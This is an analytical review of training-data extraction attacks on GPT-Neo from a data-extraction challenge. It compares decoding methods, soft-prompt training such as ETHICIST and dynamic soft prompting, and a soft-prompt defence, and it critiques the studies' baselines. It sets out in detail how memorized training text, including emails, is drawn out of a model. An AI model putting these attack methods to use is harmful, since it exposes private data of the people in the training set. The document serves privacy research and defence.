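The Delft team reports a score of 0.413 for the validation round, meaning 413 correct suffixes before the 100th error. It is unclear whether the organizers calculated this score or the team worked it out from the answers, which were due to be released on the same day as the validation scores. The score is close to the 0.405 from the team's own test on practice passages. This suggests that the team hadn't tuned its method too closely to those passages, which would probably have made it do worse on new ones.

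The size of this improvement depends on the baseline. *Targeted Attack* compares its score of 0.405 with a baseline of 0.301 and reports a gain of 34%. The organizers had put existing attacks at about 0.35, which would make the gain only about 16%. They may have used different passages or given the attacks more time, and the paper doesn't describe how its own baseline was run.

### How the published papers relate to the contest

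*Targeted Attack* is the only one of these papers written for the contest. Delft University of Technology lists it as a five-page presentation at the conference. The organizers allowed teams up to five pages to describe their attacks.

*Bag of Tricks* follows the contest's criteria, including the limit of 100 errors, but tests on its own split of the passages. Its $M_R$ figures can be converted into contest-style scores, but they are not official results, and the paper doesn't describe the work as an entry.

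Zhang and colleagues' ETHICIST used the practice passages. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives ETHICIST's recall as 62.8%. This is the share of all test prefixes answered correctly, with no cutoff for errors, so it isn't directly comparable to the Delft team's 41.3% on the validation set. The closest equivalent for the Delft attack is its exact-match rate of 49.8%.

*Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* also uses the contest data and reports exact-match rates. It compares its attack only with greedy decoding, which it describes as the only other attack for this setting that its authors knew of. *Targeted Attack* and *Bag of Tricks* had appeared three months earlier, so this baseline is weaker than the best attacks already published.

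Al-Kaswan and colleagues later compared models on the validation passages without a ranking step, so their comparison gives no contest-style scores. The contest rules would have barred most of these models, including the larger ones trained on the Pile.

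## Generating candidate suffixes

An attacker with a fixed model and a fixed 50-token prefix can still choose the decoding method. In published tests on the contest passages, GPT-Neo 1.3B's exact-match rate ranged from under 20% with random sampling to about 51% with the best method tested. Greedy decoding reached about 45%, so the more elaborate methods added at most about six percentage points.

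### The decoding methods on one example

Suppose a prefix from an email ends with "the meeting is on", and the model gives only five tokens a nonzero probability of coming next. In the training data the next word is "Tuesday", which has the second-highest probability. The table shows how often each method would pick each token.

| Method | Monday | Tuesday | Friday | Thursday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
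| Plain sampling | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | 57% | 43% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, $\eta=0.8$ | 47% | 35% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| Typical, $\phi=0.25$ | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 70% | 27% | 3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 on "Tuesday" | 48% | 16% | 18% | 12% | 6% |

Plain sampling follows the model's probabilities, so it picks "Tuesday" three times in ten. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, here "Monday", so it can never recover this suffix. Picking the most likely token at each step also doesn't guarantee the most likely sequence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes greedy decoding as an approximation of that sequence and notes that its output can be improbable as a whole.

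Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial suffixes. With two beams, it keeps "Monday" (0.40) and "Tuesday" (0.30) after the first step. It then extends both with every possible next token and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose the model has memorized the email and gives "morning" a probability of 0.95 after "Tuesday", while its best continuation of "Monday" is "at", with 0.50. The "Tuesday" path now has a probability of 0.285 and the "Monday" path 0.20, so the correct path ranks first. If the correct word had been "Friday", a two-beam search would have dropped it at the first step. At the end, the attacker can take the most probable sequence or keep all the remaining ones as candidates.

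Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws the next token from them. With $k=2$, "Monday" gets 0.40/0.70, or 57%. With $k=1$, the method is identical to greedy decoding.

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $\eta$. At $\eta=0.8$ it keeps three tokens here, since the first two add up to only 0.70. The size of the set changes from step to step. If the model gave one token a probability of 0.90, nucleus sampling would keep only that token, whereas top-k sampling with $k=10$ would keep nine others as well.

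Typical sampling prefers tokens that are about as surprising as the model expects the next token to be. A token's surprise is its negative log-probability, and the expected surprise is the entropy of the distribution:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

In the example, $H$ is 1.39. "Tuesday" has a surprise of 1.20 and "Monday" 0.92, so "Tuesday" is closer to $H$. The method adds tokens in order of closeness until their total probability reaches $\phi$. With $\phi=0.25$, "Tuesday" alone is enough, so the method excludes "Monday", the most likely token. With $\phi=0.6$, it would keep both.

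Temperature changes the probabilities without removing any token:

$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At $T=0.3$, the probability of "Monday" rises from 40% to 70%.

A repetition penalty makes the model less likely to reuse a token by dividing the logit of any token that has already appeared by a number $r$. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the effect of the penalty depends on their size. If "Monday" has a logit of 5 and "Tuesday", which has already appeared in the email, has one of 4.71, a penalty of 1.2 lowers the logit of "Tuesday" to 3.93 and its probability from 30% to 16%. The penalty makes it harder to reproduce licences and email signatures, which repeat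 themselves. A value of $r$ below 1 encourages repetition instead.

Contrastive search takes the $k$ most likely tokens and penalizes those that would make the text repetitive. It compares the model's internal representation $h_v$ of each token with the representations $h_j$ of all earlier tokens, and picks the token with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(v)=(1-\alpha)\,p(v)-\alpha\max_j \text{sim}(h_v,h_j)$$

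Suppose $\alpha=0.6$ and the highest similarity to any earlier token is 0.7 for "Monday" and 0.5 for "Tuesday". Their scores are −0.26 and −0.18, so the method selects "Tuesday". But the penalty is unrelated to memorization, and with different similarities it could just as easily reject the right token.

### How a single token can defeat an attack

An exact match requires 50 correct choices in a row. If $q_t$ is the chance that the decoding method picks the right token at step $t$, given that all earlier tokens were right, the chance of producing the whole suffix in one attempt is

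$$p_s=\prod_{t=1}^{50}q_t$$

The chance of producing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p_s)^n$. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at 49 of the steps. The outcome then depends on the remaining step:

| Chance of the right token at the hard step | Success in one attempt | Success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | almost 100% |
| 0.30 | 18% | almost 100% |
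| 0.02 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 0.001 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0, because the method removed it | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding succeeds only in the first case, or if 0.30 is the highest probability at the hard step. Sampling can produce the hard token with enough attempts, unless top-k, nucleus or typical sampling has removed it.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Greedy decoding reproduces the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct 37th token is the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picks a different one and the text diverges. If the 37th token had been right, greedy decoding would have produced the rest of the suffix. With top-k sampling at $k=40$, each attempt has a 16.2% chance of producing the entire suffix. An attacker would need about six attempts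 on average, and 13 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

Chen and Shokri (2026) measure this in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* by feeding the model the true text and counting the suffix tokens that are not the model's most probable next token. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix only when the count is zero. In the Pythia example the count is one, although the suffix is almost as well memorized as one that greedy decoding would find.

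Their own decoding method compares the target model's token probabilities with those of a reference model at every step, and favors the token whose probability under the target most exceeds its probability under the reference. It recovered some 10-token suffixes with one or two such errors. For open models, the reference was a smaller model from the same family. In the contest, this would have been a smaller GPT-Neo, which the rules excluded because it was also trained on the Pile.

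Sampling can fail to reproduce even well-memorized text, because a suffix of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has only about a 0.5% chance of being generated in full. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 mostly removes this problem. If one other token has the remaining 0.1 at each step, the correct token's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.9993, and the chance of a perfect suffix rises to 97%. Nucleus sampling at $\eta=0.6$ would exclude the other token, while top-k sampling with $k=10$ would keep it at every step.

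Carlini and colleagues preferred greedy decoding in their 2022 study because random methods are designed to produce novel text, the opposite of what an extraction attack needs. Hayes and colleagues compared the two over repeated attempts, using 10,000 Enron passages and top-k sampling at $k=40$. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the suffixes from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Sampling needed more than 17 attempts per passage to give the same share of suffixes at least an even chance of appearing. With an enormous number of attempts, sampling reached about 9%.

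Given enough attempts, a model might also produce text it never memorized. To check this, the researchers tried to make the same model reproduce emails from outside its training data. Almost none of these emails had even a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 attempts. The contest allowed an average of at most 100 guesses per prefix, so such accidental matches should be very rare.

The same experiments included GPT-Neo 1.3B, the contest's model. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo therefore had more suffixes that greedy decoding narrowly missed but sampling could find.

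The minimum probability at which a suffix counts as extractable is a convention. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) cites a minimum of 0.001 per attempt from earlier work and calls it very conservative. A contest attacker who made 100 attempts would generate a suffix with that probability about 10% of the time.

### Sampling settings and beam search

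*Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* reports the widest set of decoding experiments on the contest passages. It starts from top-k sampling with $k=10$ at temperature 1, which gave an exact-match rate of 37.0% on 1,000 passages. The attack chose among the generated suffixes by perplexity.

Every change that made sampling less random helped. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raised the rate to 48.9%, and varying it during generation gave 48.0%. Nucleus sampling worked best near $\eta=0.6$, with a rate of about 48.5%, a 31% improvement over the baseline. Larger values of $k$ produced more varied suffixes but fewer correct ones.

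The repetition penalty $r$ did not improve the rate. Mild penalties of 1.1 and 1.2 left it at about 37%, and a penalty of 1.5 lowered it to 34.7%. Encouraging repetition with $r=0.9$ nearly halved the rate, to 19.8%.

Yu and colleagues then searched for the best combination of settings automatically, using an evolutionary algorithm that tries a batch of settings and draws the next batch from around the most successful ones. After up to 1,000 rounds, the search produced $k=24$, $\eta=0.8$, $\phi=0.9$, a temperature of 0.58 and a repetition penalty of 1.04. These settings gave 49.4%, compared with 48.8% for settings the researchers had combined by hand, a difference of six passages in 1,000. Yu and colleagues don't specify which passages they used to compare settings. If they used the test passages, even this small gain could come from fitting the settings to those passages.

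Beam search did better with far less tuning:

| Beams | Exact-match rate | Memory used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 8.8 GB |
| 2 | 50.6% | 12.0 GB |
| 3 | 50.7% | 14.3 GB |
| 4 | 50.7% | 17.1 GB |
| 5 | 51.3% | 20.7 GB |
| 6 | 51.0% | 21.4 GB |
| 7 | 51.1% | 21.5 GB |

Almost all of the gain comes from adding a second beam. Results with two to seven beams differ by at most seven passages, too few to tell them apart. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* likewise found that wider beams helped up to about five and then made little difference. Yu and colleagues recommend no more than two beams because wider beams use more memory. The P100, the organizers' provisional hardware, has at most 16 GB, so four or more beams would have needed smaller batches.

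The first row of the table is probably mislabeled. Beam search with one beam is greedy decoding, but this row exactly matches the paper's result for random sampling at temperature 1 on all three measures. The jump from 37.0% to 50.6% therefore reflects both the switch from random to deterministic decoding and the increase from one path to two.

### Context windows, look-ahead and shifted positions

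Yu and colleagues also designed three methods for extraction after noticing two kinds of failure. In one, a wrong token makes the rest of the suffix wrong too. For example, the model reproduces part of a Texas Instruments licence correctly, then continues with "Redistribution and use" where the original has "TI SHALL NOT". In the other, only one or two tokens are wrong and the text after them is correct.

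The first method combines predictions from several context windows. During training, programs cut text into blocks of fixed length, so a passage can start in the middle of a sentence. The researchers therefore ask the model for the next token several times, each time with a different number of preceding tokens. If $w_i$ is the length of the $i$-th window, the combined probability is

$$f(x_n;\mathcal W_w)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\epsilon_i\,f(x_n\mid x_{n-w_i},\dots,x_{n-1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\epsilon_i}$$

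They use four windows: the full context, and the context without its first one, two or three tokens. The weights are $\epsilon_i=0.9^i$. In the email example, suppose the four windows give "Tuesday" probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.40, and "Monday" 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The weighted averages are 0.41 for "Tuesday" and 0.35 for "Monday", so "Tuesday" moves ahead.

A second version replaces the probabilities with votes. For each window, the most likely token gets five points, the next gets four, and so on down to one. The program then averages the points.

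The weighted version raised the exact-match rate from 19.5% to 47.4%, and the voting version raised it to 46.7%. The paper concludes that context windows are "significantly more useful" than its other methods.

Look-ahead uses the token after next to judge the next one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $x_n$ given the following token $x_{n+1}$ and the earlier text $x_{<n}$ is

$$f(x_n\mid x_{n+1},x_{<n})=\frac{f(x_{n+1}\mid x_n,x_{<n})\,f(x_n\mid x_{<n})}{\sum_{x'_n}f(x_{n+1}\mid x'_n,x_{<n})\,f(x'_n\mid x_{<n})}$$

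Suppose "morning" has a probability of 0.95 after "Tuesday" and 0.10 after any other day. If the following word is "morning", the probability of "Tuesday" rises from 0.30 to

$$\frac{0.95\times0.30}{0.95\times0.30+0.10\times0.70}=0.80$$

The difficulty is that the attacker doesn't know the following word either, and the paper doesn't explain how the program chooses it.

The sum covers the whole vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, so Yu and colleagues include only the $\lambda$ most likely ones. The exact-match rate rose from 19.5% to 33.1% with $\lambda=10$, 35.5% with $\lambda=20$ and 36.7% with $\lambda=30$. The computation required grows in proportion to $\lambda$. Beam search can also use later tokens to correct an earlier choice, and it reached 50.6% with only two paths.

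The third method tries to restore the passage's original position. GPT-Neo adds a code for its position to every token. A passage might have sat in the middle of a long block during training, but in an attack the prefix starts at the first position. Yu and colleagues compute the perplexity $P$ of the prefix $p$ at a series of shifted positions $c^i$ and generate the suffix from the best one:

$$c=\underset{c^i\in\mathcal C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;P(p,c^i)$$

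This lowered the exact-match rate from 19.5% to 16.4%, although it also reduced the average number of wrong tokens per suffix from about 27 to 21. The drop would have been larger under the contest's scoring, from 191 correct suffixes before the 100th error to about 64.

Combining methods didn't help. Context windows with two beams gave 46.7%, and the automatically tuned settings with two beams gave 46.4%, both below the 50.6% for two beams alone.

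### Two baselines

The paper measures its gains against two different baselines for the same model and doesn't explain why they differ. The baseline is 37.0% for temperature, beam search and automatic tuning, and 19.5% for context windows, look-ahead and position shifting.

The paper's labels may explain the difference between the two baselines. It always labels the lower one "a single trial" and often labels the higher one "5 trials". In the sample attack that Google Research published for the contest, the number of trials is the number of guesses for each prefix. If "trial" means the same thing here, one random suffix per prefix is right 19.5% of the time, and the best of five is right 37.0% of the time. But the paper also labels the 37.0% baseline as a single trial in its beam-search and ranking tables, so this explanation isn't certain.

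The effect on the reported gains is large:

| Method | Exact-match rate | Baseline | Relative gain | Points above greedy (45.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five beams | 51.3% | 37.0% | 39% | +6.3 |
| Two beams | 50.6% | 37.0% | 37% | +5.6 |
| Automatic tuning | 49.4% | 37.0% | 34% | +4.4 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 48.9% | 37.0% | 32% | +3.9 |
| Context windows, weighted | 47.4% | 19.5% | 143% | +2.4 |
| Context windows, voting | 46.7% | 19.5% | 139% | +1.7 |
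| Look-ahead, $\lambda=30$ | 36.7% | 19.5% | 88% | −8.3 |
| Position shifting | 16.4% | 19.5% | −16% | −28.6 |

Context windows have by far the largest relative gain, but they recover fewer suffixes than automatic tuning or two beams. The paper's claim that they are the most useful method therefore depends on measuring their gain against a lower baseline. Its overview chart has the same problem because it shows results from both baselines on one scale. The paper also reports a 37% gain from automatic tuning, but its own figures work out to 34%.

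### How much of the gain comes from removing randomness

Greedy decoding is a fairer baseline because it takes one attempt and has no settings to tune. *Bag of Tricks* doesn't clearly report a result for it, but *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data* reports an average of 45.0% over five random test sets, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Al-Kaswan and colleagues later measured 45.6% on the validation passages. These are different samples of the same benchmark, so a gap of two or three points from Yu and colleagues' results could be chance, but the eight-point gap between greedy decoding and the 37.0% baseline is too large to be chance.

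By this estimate, switching from random sampling to greedy decoding would account for 8.0 of the 11.9 points that Yu and colleagues gained at temperature 0.3, 8.0 of the 14.3 points they gained with five beams, and 25.5 of the 27.9 points they gained with weighted context windows.

The voting version of the context windows provides more direct evidence. The paper doesn't specify whether the program samples the next token from the combined scores or takes the highest-scoring one. If it sampled in proportion to the scores, a token that all four windows ranked first would have only a one-in-three chance of being chosen (five points out of 15). Fifty correct choices in a row would be practically impossible, so given the exact-match rate of 46.7%, the program almost certainly takes the highest-scoring token. This is close to greedy decoding with four slightly different contexts, and the result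 is within two percentage points of greedy decoding's.

The same is probably true of the weighted version. The four contexts differ by at most three tokens at the far end of the prefix, so they should usually give very similar predictions. Averaging them might correct an occasional close call like the one between "Monday" and "Tuesday", but it seems unlikely to more than double the success rate if the program still sampled at random.

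Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, repeated several of the experiments. They took Yu and colleagues' best settings for each method, generated 20 candidates for each of 1,000 contest passages and picked the most likely one. A second table in their paper gives results "after 5 trials":

| Method | First table | After 5 trials |
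|---|---|---|
| Combined settings from automatic tuning | 50.7% | 50.8% |
| Nucleus sampling | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Temperature | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Typical sampling | 47.4% | 50.2% |
| Top-k sampling | 39.7% | 46.5% |
| Repetition penalty | 38.8% | 45.0% |

All six rates are higher in the second column, and the most random methods improve most. The gap between top-k sampling and the combined settings shrinks from 11 points to about four. One would expect this if the five trials added more candidates, because extra attempts make up for randomness. Averaging over five runs would be unlikely to raise every rate. But the paper gives 20 candidates per prefix for both tables and doesn't explain the difference.

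In either case, the better methods all peak at about 51%, as beam search did in Yu and colleagues' tests. Al Sahili and colleagues also found that the gains level off after about 20 candidates per prefix. On 15,000 passages, the combined settings scored 49.0%.

This limit probably exists because all these attacks generate suffixes to which the model assigns high probability, then submit the most probable one. For about half of the passages, that seems to be the true suffix, and any careful search will find it. For the others, an attack can generate the true suffix and still submit a more probable one.

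### The Delft team's comparison

The Delft team had a different aim when it chose a decoding method for its contest entry. Its attack selected the final suffix in a separate step, so *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* compares methods by candidate coverage. The team tested them on 100 prefixes:

| Method in the paper | Settings | Candidates per prefix | Coverage |
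|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $k=10$ | 10 | 0.50 |
| Contrastive search | $\alpha=0.6$, $k=4$ | 1 | 0.28 |
| Contrastive search | $\alpha=0.6$, $k=4$ | 10 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive search | $\alpha=0.6$, $k=4$ | 100 | 0.69 |
| Beam search | 10 beams | 10 | 0.67 |
| Beam search | 25 beams | 25 | 0.53 |
| Beam search | 50 beams | 3 | 0.57 |

Four other contrastive search settings gave between 0.46 and 0.52 with ten candidates. The team chose $\alpha=0.6$ and $k=4$ with 100 candidates for its full attack.

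In the paper's text, the team names contrastive search as the method with the highest recall, their term for coverage. But with ten candidates each, beam search with ten beams covered 67 prefixes and contrastive search covered 58. Contrastive search needed 100 candidates to reach 69. The team objected to beam search mainly because it was too slow and used too much memory when run with enough beams to compete.

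The memory problem is plausible, since beam search must hold all its partial suffixes at once, and the requirement grows quickly in Yu and colleagues' figures. The speed problem is more surprising, because ten beams need roughly a tenth as many next-token predictions as 100 separate suffixes. The paper gives no running time for beam search. Ten candidates would also have left far fewer wrong suffixes to reject in the next stage.

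With only 100 prefixes, each result has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points, which is too large to tell which method is best. Oddly, 25 beams with 25 candidates covered 14 fewer prefixes than ten beams with ten. In the other studies, wider beams brought little improvement but no such drop.

The labels in the table are also doubtful. Greedy decoding and contrastive search are both deterministic, so running either of them ten times on the same prefix should give the same suffix each time. Ten "greedy" candidates with $k=10$ must have come from random sampling, most likely top-k. The "contrastive search" candidates must also have varied, because coverage rose from 0.28 with one candidate to 0.69 with a hundred.

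The software may explain this. The paper calls its settings penalty_alpha and top_k, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does. That library runs contrastive search only when random sampling is off. With sampling on, it ignores the penalty and performs ordinary top-k sampling. The 28% coverage from a single candidate would fit this explanation, since it is well below the 45% from greedy decoding and somewhat above the 19.5% in *Bag of Tricks*, which may come from single samples at $k=10$. If the explanation is right, the entry succeeded by sampling 100 suffixes, drawing each token from the four most likely, and the contrastive penalty had no effect.

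About a third of the true suffixes never appeared among the 100 candidates, whichever decoding method the team used. They had changed only the decoding, and suggested that prompt engineering or prefix-tuning, which add to or alter the model's input, might recover more of the suffixes.

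## Training soft prompts to draw out memorized text

The Delft team suggested changing the model's input as well as the decoding. The most successful input change on the contest passages has been a soft prompt, a sequence of trained vectors placed before the prefix. Under greedy decoding, a soft prompt raised GPT-Neo 1.3B's exact-match rate from 45.0% to 54.3%. The best later results are about 65%, compared with about 51% for the best decoding methods alone. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from text stored in the model's weights and how much from what the vectors learned from the practice passages.

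### How the vectors are trained

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it looks up in a table. GPT-Neo 1.3B uses 2,048 numbers per token. An ordinary prompt can only use the 50,000 or so embeddings in the table, but the vectors in a soft prompt can take any values. They usually don't correspond to any word, so nobody can type them as text.

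To train a soft prompt, the attacker:

1. chooses a length, such as 100 vectors, and fills them with the embeddings of random words;
2. takes a batch of known training passages and puts the vectors before each 50-token prefix;
3. runs the model on the vectors, the prefix and the true suffix, and computes the loss on the suffix;
4. computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each number in the vectors;
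5. moves those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, while the model's own weights stay fixed;
6. repeats this with the next batch, usually going through all the passages many times.

The attacker then puts the trained vectors before each new prefix and generates a suffix as usual. In the earlier email example, the model gave "Monday" a probability of 0.40 and the correct "Tuesday" 0.30. If vectors trained on other passages changed these to 0.35 and 0.45, greedy decoding would pick "Tuesday".

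A prompt of 100 vectors contains 204,800 numbers, about 0.016% of the model's parameter count. Zhang and colleagues trained only these numbers because they wanted to bring out what the model had already memorized, which ruled out changing its weights, and because training so few numbers remains practical for much larger models. Each of their experiments took less than 20 hours on one graphics card.

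### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, a way to insert vectors in place of token embeddings, and thousands of passages from the training data. Contest entrants had all three, but a company that offers its model only through a text interface provides neither the weights nor a way to insert vectors.

Outside the contest, the practice passages are the harder requirement to meet. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker has some of the training data, because large training sets generally include public data such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. But the organizers had also chosen practice passages that the model had memorized. Without such a list, an attacker would first have to find memorized text, perhaps by testing the model on long stretches of well-known documents. *Retracing the Past* (2025), which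 presents an attack that needs no training data, notes that many extraction methods depend on this kind of prior knowledge.

### Training on the suffix alone

Ozdayi and colleagues, most of them at Amazon's Alexa AI, introduced the attack in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*. They compared two losses. With $z$ for the soft prompt, $p$ for the prefix and $s$ for the suffix, these are

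$$L_{\text{whole}}=-\frac{1}{100}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{50}\log\Pr(p_i\mid z,p_{<i})+\sum_{i=1}^{50}\log\Pr(s_i\mid z,p,s_{<i})\right]$$

$$L_{\text{suffix}}=-\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\log\Pr(s_i\mid z,p,s_{<i})$$

The first loss is the one developers normally use to train language models. It includes errors in predicting the prefix, which the attacker already has. The second includes only errors on the tokens the attacker has to find.

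Prompts trained with either loss beat greedy decoding without a prompt at every length tested, and the suffix loss did best. Ozdayi and colleagues didn't investigate why, but a likely explanation is that most of the whole-sequence loss comes from the prefixes, which the attacker doesn't need to predict. In later measurements, GPT-Neo 1.3B's average loss on these suffixes was about 0.2 per token. The loss on the prefixes is probably much higher, because the model has little or no context for their first tokens. If it were 1.0 per token, the prefixes would account for five-sixths of the whole-sequence loss.

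Training one prompt took just under an hour on eight graphics cards.

| Model | Greedy, no soft prompt | Greedy, 100 vectors | Best result with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 16.9% | 25.8% | 28.3% (15 beams, 100 vectors) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45.0% | 54.3% | 61.4% (20 beams, 150 vectors) |

Lengthening the prompts beyond 100 vectors helped little. The loss on the test passages didn't rise during training, so the researchers ruled out overfitting as the cause.

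The 61.4% combines the effects of the soft prompt and beam search. Without a soft prompt, beam search reached about 51% in Yu and colleagues' tests, so the prompt probably added about ten percentage points. The prompt added a similar amount under greedy decoding, which suggests that the soft prompt and beam search mostly recover different suffixes. The 61.4% is the highest result from many combinations of prompt length and beam width, so it is probably slightly too high.

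### Smoothing out unlikely tokens

A low average loss doesn't guarantee that an attacker can generate the suffix, because one unlikely token is enough to prevent an exact match. In ETHICIST, Zhang and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss for the tokens that the model finds hardest:

$$L=L_{\text{MLE}}+\alpha L_{\text{smooth}},\qquad L_{\text{smooth}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Pr(s_{\sigma(i)}\mid z,p,s_{<\sigma(i)})$$

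$L_{\text{MLE}}$ is the ordinary suffix loss, named after maximum likelihood estimation, and $\sigma(i)$ is the position of the token with the $i$-th highest loss. The researchers set $N=5$ and $\alpha=0.7$. The program picks the five highest-loss tokens again as training proceeds.

The model can give two 50-token suffixes the same total probability even when their token probabilities differ. In an even suffix, every token has a probability of about 0.916. In an uneven suffix, 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.02.

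| | Even suffix | Uneven suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole suffix | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $L_{\text{MLE}}$ | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| $L_{\text{smooth}}$ | 0.088 | 0.790 |
| Total loss $L$ | 0.150 | 0.641 |

The ordinary loss is the same for both suffixes, but the smoothing term is nine times larger for the uneven one because the unlikely token is one of only five in the average. Training therefore adjusts the vectors much more strongly to raise that token's probability. Each of the five hardest tokens has a weight of $1/50+0.7/5=0.16$ in the total loss, eight times the 0.02 weight of any other token.

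Plain sampling would produce both suffixes equally often, since only the total probability matters. The methods attackers actually use can favor the even suffix. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used nucleus sampling at $\eta=0.7$. In the even suffix, the right token's probability exceeds 0.7 at every step, so every attempt succeeds. In the uneven suffix, if a wrong token has most of the remaining 0.98 at the hard step, nucleus sampling discards the right token and every attempt fails.

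In one real case, the correct suffix for a prefix had a higher total loss than a wrong one, but its least likely token had a probability of about 0.45, compared with 0.1 for the least likely token in the wrong suffix. The model generated the correct suffix in 74 of 100 attempts.

On 1,000 test passages, the attack's exact-match rate was 50.9% without a soft prompt, 61.2% with one, and 62.8% with the smoothing term as well. All three versions used ETHICIST's own confidence score to choose among 100 candidates. The soft prompt therefore added 10.3 points and smoothing added 1.6, or 16 passages. When the researchers chose candidates by perplexity instead, smoothing gave a similar gain, from 60.8% to 62.3%. Results varied by only about half a point between training runs, so the effect of smoothing is probably real, though small.

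Smoothing can't explain most of the difference between ETHICIST and the earlier attack by Ozdayi and colleagues. With greedy decoding and 100 vectors, ETHICIST reached 58.7%, compared with 54.3% for the earlier attack. ETHICIST also trained its vectors for longer, with up to about 7,900 updates compared with about 1,600, and used twice the learning rate. The test passages were different too. Longer training may have contributed more than the new loss.

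With beam search, ETHICIST reached 64.5%, about six points higher than with greedy decoding. Beam search gives a similar improvement without a soft prompt.

### Later versions of the attack

The attacks so far use the same vectors for every prefix. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, trained a second neural network, a generator, to produce new vectors for each prefix. They trained it with the suffix loss and again kept the target model fixed. Their results on GPT-Neo 1.3B include two ordinary text prompts for comparison:

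| Text or vectors before the prefix | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| First 50 tokens of the model's vocabulary | 39.2% |
| A copy of the prefix | 10.0% |
| Fixed soft prompt | 53.2% |
| Soft prompt from the generator | 65.1% |

Extra input doesn't improve extraction by itself. Copying the prefix is especially harmful, probably because after the same 50 tokens appear twice in a row, the model tends to start generating them again.

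The generator worked only with carefully chosen initial weights. With random ones, it produced vectors unlike any embedding the model had processed before, and the exact-match rate was zero. Wang and colleagues instead initialized it to pass the prefix's embeddings through unchanged, then trained it from there. When they gave the generator the same input for every prefix, the rate on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo fell from 70.2% to 63.0%, close to the 64.1% of a fixed soft prompt. The generator's advantage therefore comes from adapting to the prefix, although it also has more capacity than a fixed prompt to learn from the practice passages.

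Yang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *CoSPED*, kept a fixed prompt and changed the loss. One addition increases the number of hard tokens in the smoothing term when the overall loss is high. Another gives extra weight to tokens that the model often gets wrong, many of which are common words. Their best result was 65.2%, compared with 62.3% for ETHICIST in the same table.

This is weak evidence that the new losses are better, because Yang and colleagues tried 16 combinations, which scored between 61.2% and 64.9%, and the highest of so many scores will be partly luck. They also proposed a decoding method that picks the candidate whose share of distinct tokens is closest to a target value. It was faster than ordinary beam search but scored slightly lower, at 64.2% compared with 64.5%.

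Their results add little support for ETHICIST's smoothing gain. Adding the same term raised their rate from 61.2% to 62.7%, but some of their figures may be copied from earlier papers instead of newly measured. Several match the published values to the decimal, including the 61.2%, the 58.7% for greedy decoding with a soft prompt and the 45.0% for the model without one.

The attack also works on Pythia 1.4B, where CoSPED reached 51.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Pythia's design, including the way it encodes positions. A simpler explanation is that the organizers chose the passages because GPT-Neo 1.3B could reproduce them. Even without a soft prompt, Pythia 1.4B has a lower rate on these passages, 41.6% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

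### Defences

Ozdayi and colleagues also trained a soft prompt to make extraction harder. A company that offers access to its model would put a single trained vector before every customer's input. The rule depends on a threshold $\theta$:

- If the loss on the known suffixes is below $\theta$, change the vector to raise the loss.
- If the loss is above $\theta$, change the vector to lower it.
- Stop when the average loss over a full pass through the passages reaches $\theta$.

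This makes the suffixes less likely without raising the loss indefinitely, which would ruin the model's other output. The company can choose a higher $\theta$ for more privacy or a lower one for better predictions. Training takes a minute or two.

| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Exact-match rate | Perplexity on unseen Pile text |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.0% | 9.21 |
| $\theta=0.5$ | 10.8% | 9.76 |
| $\theta=0.75$ | 2.2% | 10.27 |
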